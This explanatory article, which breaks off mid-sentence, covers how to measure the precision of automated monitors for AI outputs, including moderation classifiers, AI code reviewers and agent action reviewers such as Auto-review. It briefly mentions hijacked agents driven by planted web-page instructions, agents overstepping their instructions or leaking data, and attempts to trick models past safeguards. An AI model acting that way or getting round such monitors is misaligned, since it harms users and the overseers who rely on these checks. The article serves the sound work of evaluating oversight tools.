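# Estimating the precision of automated monitors for risky AI outputs, and deciding which to enable

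## What monitors flag and what precision measures

An automated monitor is a check that reads what an AI system produces and marks some of it as risky. The output may be code, a chat reply or a command that a software agent is about to run. The risk may be a bug, a leaked password or help with a weapon. Companies run these checks because people cannot read everything. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

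A monitor flags outputs that may be risky, and many of its flags are wrong. Precision is the share of flags that are right. A wrong flag wastes an engineer's time or blocks the answer to a harmless question, and after enough wrong flags, people start to ignore the monitor. Most monitors contain many separate checks, called rules, that a team can turn on or off individually. A team that knows the precision of every rule can decide which ones to enable. But monitors don't list their own mistakes, so the team has to estimate precision from failures that come to light later or that someone looks for, and the estimate becomes outdated as the AI system changes.

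### Kinds of monitor

A pattern rule looks for a fixed shape in the text or structure of an output. Google gives an example from Error Prone, its tool for catching mistakes in Java code during compilation. Programmers often reduce a 64-bit number to 32 bits by shifting it 32 places to the right and combining the result with the original through exclusive-or, which returns zero when both inputs are the same. If the number had only 32 bits to begin with, the shift does nothing, so the result is always zero. The code still compiles and runs. The rule takes source code as input and outputs a location and a message. Google fixed 31 instances in its own code when it enabled the check.

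A trained classifier learns what to flag from labelled examples instead of a hand-written pattern. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes one that takes text or an image. It returns a yes-or-no flag for the whole item, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. Each category works as a separate rule, flagging the item when its score exceeds a threshold. In OpenAI's sample, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38.

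A flag on a violent frame from a war film fits the category, but a film archive would find nothing wrong with the frame. OpenAI also warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag when it discusses the harmful thing the model declines to help with. A team therefore has to define what it considers a failure before it can count failures. It also has to know what the classifier reads. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs classifiers over everything its Fable models take in, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

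The AI reviewer is a language model that writes its flags as prose comments. Most earlier automated reviewers showed the model the changed lines and at most a little of the surrounding code. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe reads the change, can open the rest of the repository (the project's full store of code) and can run the code to check a suspected problem. It has no fixed list of rules. The closest equivalent to switching rules on or off is changing its written instruction, which can range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. With a broader instruction, the reviewer misses fewer bugs but makes more spurious comments.

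### The two-by-two table

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures. A monitor flags 150 outputs, and 90 of those flags are correct. The other 60 flags are false alarms. The monitor misses 10 failures and correctly leaves 9,840 outputs unflagged.

| | Failure | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,840 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

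All the basic measures are ratios of two cells or totals in this table.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | failures ÷ all outputs | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% |
| Precision | correct flags ÷ all flags | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% |
| Recall | correct flags ÷ all failures | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ all acceptable outputs | 60 ÷ 9,900 ≈ 0.6% |
| Lift | precision ÷ base rate | 60% ÷ 1% = 60 |

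Precision measures how many flags are worth a reviewer's time, here three in five. Recall measures how much protection the monitor provides, and this one catches nine failures in ten. Lift compares the monitor with random selection. A flagged output here is 60 times as likely to be a failure as an output picked at random. If the monitor had picked its 150 outputs at random, it would have caught one or two failures. Its precision would have been about 1% and its lift 1, which means that a flag gives no information about whether an output is a failure. With a base rate of 1%, even a monitor that makes no errors has a lift of only 100.

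Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the monitor sorts correctly, is of little use. The monitor in the example is 99.3% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

Some cells are harder to fill in than others. A team knows immediately that its monitor flagged 150 of 10,000 outputs. To split the 150 into 90 and 60, somebody has to check all 150. To find the 10 missed failures, somebody has to search the 9,850 outputs that the monitor didn't flag. Precision therefore usually takes less work to measure than recall, and published recall figures often carry a restriction. For example, Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer's recall on bugs that people had already identified. Such a test cannot show how many bugs everyone missed, or whether a new finding outside that set is correct.

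Unflagged outputs can still be failures. In the example, about one unflagged output in a thousand is a failure, which is a tenth of the base rate. Trębacz and colleagues describe a serious risk that teams will read a clean review as a guarantee.

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Many people use "false positive rate" for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. In the example, 60 of the 150 flags are wrong, so that share is 40%. Statisticians define the false positive rate as the share of acceptable outputs that are flagged, which here is 60 of 9,900, or 0.6%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 1% for a monitor whose flags are wrong 40% of the time. The two rates differ this much because failures are rare, and the gap widens as failures become rarer.

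Weather forecasters have also confused two such quantities for decades, the "false alarm rate" and the "false alarm ratio". *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction notice, reports a survey of American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007. Of the 26 articles that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The notice corrects an earlier paper by the same researchers, who had written "rate" for "ratio" and swapped the headings of the two-by-two table. It recommends that researchers state how they calculate each figure, which is still the best way to avoid the confusion.

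Google reports an "effective false-positive rate" of just below 5% for Tricorder, the platform that shows its engineers the results of static analysis (the examination of code without running it). An effective false positive is a flag that a developer saw but took no positive action on. The rate covers only flags that someone has seen, so it is close to 1 minus precision, which puts precision at about 95%. A reader who took it for a false positive rate in the statistical sense would badly misjudge precision. In the example, a 5% false positive rate would mean 495 wrong flags among the 9,900 acceptable outputs, compared with 90 correct flags, and precision would be 15%.

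Even then the match is only approximate, because Google's definition depends on what the developer did. A correct flag counts against the rule if the developer failed to understand it, and a mistaken flag does not count if it prompted somebody to tidy the code.

The number of false positives alone doesn't show how precise a classifier is. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company charges customers for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, in categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives". A category can have few wrong flags because its classifier is precise, or because hardly anyone sends borderline requests.

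### What counts as one output

A monitor's precision depends on what its owner counts as one output. The unit can be a line of code, a comment, a whole review, a turn in a conversation, a whole conversation or a user account.

A monitor's precision per conversation depends on how its flags cluster, even when its precision per turn stays the same. The same 10,000 outputs could be turns in 1,000 conversations of ten turns each, with a flagged conversation counted as correct if at least one of its flags is correct. With 90 correct flags and 60 wrong ones, precision per turn is 60%. If the correct flags all come from 15 conversations in which a user kept pressing for something harmful, and the wrong flags fall in 60 other conversations, one in each, the monitor is right about 15 of the 75 conversations it flags, so its precision per conversation is 20%. If instead the correct flags fall in 90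 separate conversations, and the wrong ones come from ten other conversations with writers working on violent novels, precision per conversation is 90%.

A low rate of wrong flags per turn can still affect a large share of accounts. If wrong flags fell independently on 0.6% of acceptable turns, a user with 100 turns, all acceptable, would have about a 45% chance of at least one flag. A rule that suspends accounts after a single flag would then suspend many innocent users.

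Published figures on code review often mix units. The usual unit is the pull request, a proposed change awaiting approval. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that its Codex agent wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. The first percentage is a share of pull requests and the second is a share of comments. Their product, 17%, would be the share of pull requests that changed only if each pull request that received comments had exactly one.

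Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of the company's pull requests now receive substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced its AI reviewer. This measures how often pull requests are flagged, and it would rise just as much if the new comments were wrong. InfoQ (2026) adds that 31% of pull requests under 50 lines produced findings, with an average of 0.5 issues, or about 1.6 findings for each small pull request that had any. It also relays Anthropic's statement that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings incorrect. That figure is a share of findings, as precision is, but it counts only the errors that engineers marked. Because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it, the figure doesn't establish a precision of 99%.

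It usually makes sense to measure precision in the unit the action applies to, such as comments if an engineer reads them one by one, or accounts if the penalty is suspension.

### What enabling a rule can mean

To enable a rule is to let its flags have some effect, and the effects vary widely in force.

- Record only. The rule runs and stores its flags while everything else carries on as before, an arrangement known as shadow mode. Amazon's cloud business offers it as "detect mode" in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The code-scanning company Semgrep, in an older version of its product, started new customers' default rules in a mode called Monitor.
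- Show a comment. Google displays Tricorder's results as grey boxes beside the code under review, and the author may ignore them.
- Hold for a person. The output waits in a queue until somebody has looked at it. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a check that only returns scores, and lists human review among the responses that a developer can attach to them.
- Block. A chat service replaces the reply with a standard message. For code, Google builds its most dependable checks into the compiler, so that the offending program does not build at all.
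- Return to the generating model. GitHub, which hosts code for millions of developers, runs security checks on code from AI agents such as Claude and Codex, and the agent tries to repair whatever they find before it finalises the pull request, as GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) explains.
- Reroute to another model. When a biology classifier fires on a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

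The same flag can lead to different actions depending on a setting. Users of Anthropic's apps can turn off automatic switching between models, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Semgrep now uses one set of policies to determine which rules run and another to determine what happens to their findings. Precision is only one of the reasons for choosing a setting. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) says administrators can turn off individual checks, for example when a scan takes too long.

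The choice of action also affects what a team can learn afterwards. If a rule blocks an output, nobody finds out whether that output would have done harm. If a coding agent rewrites sound code to satisfy a mistaken flag, the error may go unreported because it didn't inconvenience an engineer. Rerouting makes flag counts harder to interpret. After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic can send later turns straight to that model for about an hour without running the original one, so a single wrong flag can affect many turns but appear in the records only once.

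### The order of work

These dependencies suggest an order. First, the rule flags outputs, preferably in shadow mode to begin with. Someone then checks which flagged outputs really failed, using a method more reliable than the rule. The team uses the results to estimate precision, with a margin of error, and only then decides whether to enable the rule and how forcefully it should act.

AWS documents a small version of this routine. A developer sets a content filter to its highest strength, which covers even text rated harmful with low confidence, and sets the action to "none", so that the filter logs the passages it would have blocked without blocking them. If some of those passages look harmless, the developer lowers the strength and runs the evaluation again. Once the results look right, the developer turns blocking on.

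The team has to estimate precision again after deciding which monitors to enable, because both the monitored system and the monitor change. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration over time.

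## How the rarity of failures limits precision

In the earlier example, one output in a hundred was a failure. Many of the failures people most want to catch, such as a coding agent deleting a production database, are far rarer. As failures become rarer, precision falls even if the monitor gets no worse, because it still wrongly flags acceptable outputs at the same rate but has fewer failures to find.

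### The formula

Let r be the monitor's recall, f its false positive rate and π the base rate. Out of N outputs, πN are failures, and the monitor flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N outputs are acceptable, and the monitor flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N and gives

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies this to a monitor that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. The counts are per million outputs.

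| Base rate | Failures | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 87 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 95 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of correct flags falls by a factor of 10,000, while the number of wrong flags hardly changes. Lift rises, so a flag in the bottom row is much stronger evidence of a failure than a flag in the top row. It is still almost always wrong, because failures in that row are so rare that multiplying their probability by 95 still gives a small probability.

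The formula is easier to use in the form of odds, meaning the number of correct flags for each wrong one:

correct flags : wrong flags = (r / f) × (π / (1 − π))

Statisticians call r / f the likelihood ratio, which is 95 for this monitor. When failures are rare, more than half the flags are correct only if f is smaller than roughly r times π. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this monitor would need a false positive rate below about 0.095%. Raising recall from 95% to 100% at that base rate lifts precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lifts it to 49%.

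### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) is the best-known application of this arithmetic to computer monitoring. The base-rate fallacy is interpreting a positive test without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson begins with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

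He then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic recall of 70% and the same false positive rate, 58% of alarms are real. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect recall.

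Nobody had run experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so Axelsson drew on research on power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. A security officer might therefore learn to ignore alarms even with enough time to investigate every one.

Intrusions are so rare here that a detector is almost always correct when it raises no alarm, but a detector that never raised one would be correct about as often.

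Axelsson compared his requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, which would make between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand real. A few came close to meeting the requirement, including the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. That entrant looked for signatures of known attacks. Axelsson acknowledged two weaknesses in his argument. He had assumed the base rate instead of measuring it, and he had fixed the unit of analysis at ten log records for every kind of attack.

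Later work has mostly confirmed the difficulty. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that detectors that don't rely on known signatures still mostly have false positive rates around 1 in 100, and only rarely reach 1 in 1,000. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), researchers trained a model to detect malicious computer commands, got far more false positives than they expected, and later traced them to the base rate. They still advise against tuning the model to raise fewer alarms, because it would miss more attacks, and prefer to have analysts review the extra alarms. That works only if the analysts keep paying attention, which Axelsson doubted they would.

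Other researchers have tried to build the base rate into the score. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a measure by Gu and colleagues called intrusion detection capability. It divides the information that alarms provide about intrusions by the total uncertainty about whether an intrusion is happening. The monitor in the table would score about 0.81, 0.52 and 0.33 at its three base rates. The score falls as failures become rarer, but a reader could not easily tell from a score of 0.33 that 999 flags in 1,000 are wrong.

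Another option is to change how operators respond to flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. A low-precision flag can still justify a response that takes little effort, such as watching an account more closely.

### Converting a benchmark score

Developers usually test monitors on collections in which failures are far more common than in real use, because ten failures in a million outputs would be too few to estimate recall well. But precision measured on these enriched collections doesn't apply to live traffic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare threats, but warns that both can mislead if the test set contains too many examples of the rare class.

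The practice is still common for AI agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over, for example by planting instructions in a web page the agent reads. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

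They then tested detectors of their own. One was a simple statistical classifier based on which tools an agent used and how it behaved. Its AUROC was 0.879, so it would rank a random attacked session above a random normal one about 88% of the time. At the chosen threshold, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of normal sessions. Precision was about 80% on the test set, which had 831 attacked sessions and 825 normal ones. If only 2% of sessions were attacked, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. The AUROC would be the same because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

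To convert a benchmark result to live precision, a team puts the benchmark's recall and false positive rate into the formula with the base rate from live traffic. If a publication gives only precision and the share of failures in its test set, the team can use the odds form, multiplying the odds of a correct flag on the benchmark by the live odds of failure and dividing by the benchmark odds of failure. On a benchmark where half the outputs are failures, the monitor in the table would have 95 correct flags for each wrong one, a precision of 99%. If the live odds of failure are 1 to 999, the odds of a correct flag fall to 95 to 999, which again gives a precision of 8.7%.

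This conversion assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same in live use, but they often change. The false positive rate depends on which acceptable outputs the monitor checks. The detector described above flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. With the attack rate held at 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

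The choice of benchmark can matter even more. Abbasi and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, AlignmentCheck's implied precision at a 2% attack rate was 32% on one benchmark, with an interval from 20% to 59%, and 5.4% on another.

A small benchmark also can't establish a very low false positive rate. One of the detectors, which read the full text of each session, flagged none of the 825 acceptable sessions. Its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, so Abbasi and colleagues rightly report its precision as at least 77%, not 100%, when 2% of sessions are attacks. If 1 in 1,000 were attacks, the same evidence would show only that precision is at least about 15%. A developer who wants to show that a monitor wrongly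 flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 acceptable outputs needs to test it on several hundred thousand of them.

The live base rate is often the least certain of the three inputs. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee an agent's unethical action from its earlier steps, assumes a base rate of 8%. At that rate, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones has a precision of 44%. *PreAct-Bench* takes the 8% from research on how many user requests are malicious, and acknowledges that this isn't the rate at which AI systems misbehave. If the real rate were 0.8%, the same detector's precision would be about 7%.

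It therefore makes sense to report precision for a range of base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends for defences against attackers who use fake audio or video. The paper calculates that a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99.9% of harmless interactions would have a precision of 47.4% if one interaction in 1,000 were an attack. It also advises measuring false positives on typical harmless traffic, because deliberately difficult test cases can exaggerate how common false positives are.

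Each rule needs its own base rate, since some kinds of harm are much more common than others. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adjusts AI models' scores in a similar way, multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse in each category by how often that category appears in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A team can use the same kind of data to estimate which of its moderation rules target the rarest failures, though the estimate goes out of date if the base rates change.

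### Estimating precision from the flag rate

A team that runs a monitor always knows its flag rate, the share of outputs that it flags. This allows a shorter calculation. Out of N outputs, the correct flags number rπN, and all flags number the flag rate times N. Dividing one by the other gives

precision = recall × base rate / flag rate

In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, recall was 90%, the base rate 1% and the flag rate 1.5%, so precision is 90% × 1% / 1.5% = 60%, as before. This calculation doesn't use the false positive rate. Because recall can't exceed 100%, precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. If a monitor flags 1% of outputs and only 0.1% of outputs are failures, at least nine flags in ten are wrong, even if the monitor catches every failure.

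OpenAI's Auto-review shows what this can reveal about a real system and what it leaves uncertain. The Codex agent normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands. It has to ask permission for anything else. With Auto-review on, a second AI agent approves or denies these requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In a separate test, Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of "overeagerness", such as sending data where it shouldn't go or weakening security settings.

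The flag rate is 7 out of 720, or 0.97%. If recall on real traffic is also 90.3%, precision depends on how many of the 720 actions were dangerous. OpenAI doesn't report that number, so the base rates below are assumptions.

| Assumed base rate among reviewed actions | Dangerous actions in 720 | Correct denials out of 7 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.65 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 46% |
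| 1% | 7.2 | 6.5 | 93% |

The published figures are therefore compatible with the reviewer's denials being nearly always wrong or nearly always right. They are not compatible with a base rate above about 1.1%, because the calculated precision would exceed 100%. For the base rate to be that high, either recall would have to be lower than 90.3% or the flag rate higher than 0.97%.

OpenAI reports no precision for Auto-review's denials. It does report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved, but this rate is not a substitute for precision. The other 0.9% are wrong denials only if the users were right to approve those actions, and Trębacz and colleagues list careless approval among their reasons for building the tool.

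There is direct evidence that approval is a poor test of safety. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

The recall figure is also uncertain because the cases are synthetic. Precision is proportional to recall in the identity, so if Auto-review caught only 45% of real dangerous actions, every precision figure in the table would be half as large. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a similar check on the company's own coding agent missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. These are different kinds of danger, so the gap can't be attributed to the synthetic cases alone. Still, recall on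 synthetic cases may not hold for real ones.

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a denial by auto mode, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". Like the share of pull requests that receive comments, this is a flag rate, which doesn't measure how many flags were correct. If the classifier wrongly denied 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, about 10% of sessions with 25 reviewed actions would include a denial even if every action were harmless.

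### Two checks in sequence

Changing which outputs reach the monitor can improve precision. Auto-review already benefits from this because it reads only requests to leave the sandbox. Suppose 0.5% of those requests are dangerous and everything inside the sandbox is harmless. If Auto-review read all 10,000 actions and made mistakes at the same rate, it would wrongly deny about 52 actions instead of about 4, and its precision would fall from 46% to 6%. The drawback, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, is that a model could do harm inside the sandbox without Auto-review ever seeing it.

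A cheap monitor can do the same job as the sandbox boundary. It checks every output and passes any that look suspicious to a stronger monitor, which flags some of them. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000, the cheap monitor has 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and the stronger monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The results for a million outputs are as follows.

| Arrangement | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Recall |
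|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 950 | 99,900 | 0.9% | 95% |
| Second check alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 90% |
| Both, with independent errors | 855 | 999 | 46% | 85.5% |
| Both, where the first passes on everything the second would flag | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 90% |

If the two checks make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply. The first check's ratio of 9.5 and the second's ratio of 90 combine to 855, which raises precision to 46%. In the last row, every acceptable output that would fool the second check also fools the first, so the first check removes none of the second's wrong flags and precision is the same as with the second check alone. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, likewise argue that in automated security testing a second verdict is the only economical remedy for a noisy scorer, but that a two-stage system effectively becomes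 one stage once the scorers' errors correlate.

Anthropic's auto mode checks actions in two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes-or-no answer, and errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model reasons through the case before answering again. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on the 52 real cases of overstepping. The last two columns show the formula's results at two assumed base rates.

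| | False positive rate | Recall | Precision at 0.1% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 93.4% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 83% | 17% | 68% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrong flags and about 11% of the correct ones. This greatly improves precision, but it raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

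These numbers don't show how much the two stages' errors overlap, because Anthropic doesn't report how the second stage performs on all traffic. There is reason to expect some overlap, since both stages read the same input and differ only in the final instruction. If that input lacks the fact that would show an action to be harmless, more reasoning may not supply it.

New evidence should help more than a second opinion on the old evidence. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a system in which a scanner looks for weaknesses in a website and a language model then checks each finding. Before the model decides, the system sends the suspicious request to the website again and records the response, which gives the model evidence beyond the scanner's suspicion. The researchers also note that the combined recall of any such system can't exceed the scanner's, because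 the model checks only what the scanner flags.

For this reason, developers usually set a low threshold for the first check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that does this to catch attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. The first check sends about 10% of traffic to the second, whose threshold is set so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if run alone. The first check uses about a third as much compute as the second, so the pair uses about 43% as much as running the second on everything. Even a flag rate of 0.1% doesn't guarantee high precision. If one conversation in 10,000 were a real attack and the system flagged one in 1,000, at most 10% of its flags could be correct.

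The second check can be limited to some of the flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) combines a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals, with a more expensive language model. The probe has two thresholds, and only outputs that score between them go to the language model. The rest keep the probe's classification. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more outputs to the language model, which raises the cost. Outputs above the upper threshold are flagged without a second check, so the precision of those flags depends on the probe alone.

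## Confirming whether a flagged output really failed

The calculations so far require knowing which flags are correct. In practice, a team has to decide what evidence is enough to confirm that a flagged output failed, and that choice can change a rule's measured precision severalfold. Some of the evidence arrives months late, and there may never be any if the monitor blocked the output.

### Kinds of evidence

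| Evidence | Correct flags it misses | Wrong flags it can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| An expert agrees with the flag | Faults the expert doesn't recognise | Faults that look plausible but can't occur in practice |
| The author changes the output | Faults the author didn't understand or didn't think worth fixing | Sound code that the author rewrote for another reason |
| Somebody later fixes or reverts the change | Bugs nobody has found, or whose cause nobody can trace | Changes that merely touched the same lines, or that a team withdrew after changing its plans |
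| An incident in production | Faults that testing caught first, or that did harm nobody noticed | Harmless changes that went out at the same time as the real cause |
| An exploit works or a test fails | Faults nobody wrote the right test for | Sound code that fails a faulty test |

If a security engineer breaks into a program through the line that a rule flagged, that is very strong evidence that the flag was correct. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the flag was wrong, because a more patient attacker might still succeed.

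An expert can judge any flag, including one on an output that never caused trouble. But a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how serious a fault is. Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues sorted warnings into false positives, trivial bugs and serious bugs in *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software*, so a tool's precision depends on whether trivial bugs count as true positives. Experts also make mistakes, but a team can correct for them if it knows how often they happen.

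A user's successful appeal is evidence that the flag was wrong, but many users with good grounds never appeal.

Fixing a faulty output before release is evidence that the flag was correct, but it can also prevent an incident that would have confirmed the flag. Suppose a rule flags 100 outputs, 60 of them correctly, and their authors fix 50 of those 60 before release. Only ten faulty outputs are left to cause an incident. A team that counted incidents would estimate the rule's precision at 10% or less, when it is actually 60%. The more faults the authors fixed, the lower that estimate would be.

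### The 2009 FindBugs review

Google's experience with FindBugs, which searches compiled Java programs for patterns that lead to bugs, shows how much the definition matters. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a week in May 2009 when hundreds of Google engineers worked through FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 (44% of those reviewed), and fixed only 640 (16%).

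Precision was 44% if a bug report counts as confirmation, but 16% if only a fix counts. Google concluded that many of the warnings pointed to actual bugs, and that a significant fraction of those bugs weren't important enough to fix. Because the two figures measure different things, a team couldn't tell which tool was better by comparing the 44% with another tool's fix rate of, say, 30%. Both percentages also apply only to the warnings that engineers reviewed. Unless the engineers picked these at random, precision could be higher or lower among the 58% they didn't review.

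Google's later measure, the effective false positive, is closer to the fix rate because it depends on whether developers act on a flag. The reasoning is that the developers who use a tool, rather than the people who write it, decide whether to trust it.

A correct warning can fail this test for years if programmers misunderstand it. In 2014, Google's Error Prone team added a check for a text-formatting function that fills in only the placeholder %s, though similar functions accept many others. The check warned programmers who supplied more values than the function would insert. About once a week, someone reported the warning as wrong because their code had as many placeholders as values. The warning was right every time, because the programmer had used a placeholder that the function didn't support. The team reworded the message to say that only %s works, and the complaints stopped. The check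 still flagged the same code, but fewer of its flags were effective false positives.

The measured rate of false positives also depends on how a company counts inaction. In January 2018, Google's reviewers clicked "Please fix" on automated comments more than 5,000 times a day, and reviewers and authors clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day, so about 5% of the clicks were negative. Neither count includes comments that people read and ignored, although these fit the definition of an effective false positive.

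The measure also only works if whoever receives a flag can decline to act on it. If a coding agent changed its code after every flag, the effective false positive rate would be zero no matter how bad the rule was.

### Labels taken from closed warnings

Researchers who need thousands of labels often take them from a project's history. They run FindBugs on an old version of a program and on a version from about two years later. If a warning has disappeared and its file still exists, they assume a developer fixed the problem and label the warning "actionable". If the warning is still there, they label it a false alarm.

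Several studies trained classifiers on such labels to predict which warnings are actionable, and reported precision of up to 98% and recall of up to 96%. Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) reproduced these results in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, then found two errors behind them.

One was data leakage, meaning that the classifier was given information it wouldn't have in real use. Some of its inputs measured what share of the warnings in the same file, or of the same type, were actionable. The earlier researchers had calculated those shares from the later version of the program and had included the warning being classified, so the inputs in effect contained part of the answer.

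The other error was duplication, since a warning that stays open for months appears in both the training version and the test version of the program. Removing the duplicates cut the test set from 15,695 warnings to 2,615. Before that, a trivial method that looked for a matching warning in the training data and copied its label had a precision of 72% and a recall of 80%.

With both errors removed, the classifier's average precision fell from 84% to 27%, and its recall from 94% to 57%. Precision fell even though actionable warnings were more common in the cleaned data, which should have raised it. Kang and colleagues then rebuilt the leaking inputs from information available at the time. The classifier scored 0.38 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while calling every warning actionable scored 0.43.

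The labels were also poor. Two of the researchers inspected 1,357 closed warnings to see why they had disappeared. Developers had fixed the problem in 660 cases (49%), and 176 warnings (13%) were false alarms. For the other 520 (38%), the researchers couldn't tell. In one of these, the warning vanished when a developer rewrote the surrounding code to change what it did. Between 49% and 87% of the "actionable" labels were right, depending on how many of the unclear cases were real fixes.

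An open warning isn't necessarily a false alarm either. Kang and colleagues looked at 11 projects whose developers list the warnings they want FindBugs to suppress. On average, the list covered 31% of a project's open warnings, with a range of 0% to 96%. Developers may never have looked at the rest.

Kang and colleagues recommend using the project's history to find candidates and then having people label them. Their two annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A team that checks its monitor this way should keep "unknown" as a separate answer, because counting the unknown cases as failures or as false alarms would move the estimate by up to 38 percentage points here.

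### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

If a monitor flags proposed code changes, later bugs can show which flags were correct, provided someone knows which change caused each bug. Some developers record this, as Linux kernel developers do with "Fixes:" tags, but most don't. Researchers usually reconstruct it with a method called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, describe its three steps:

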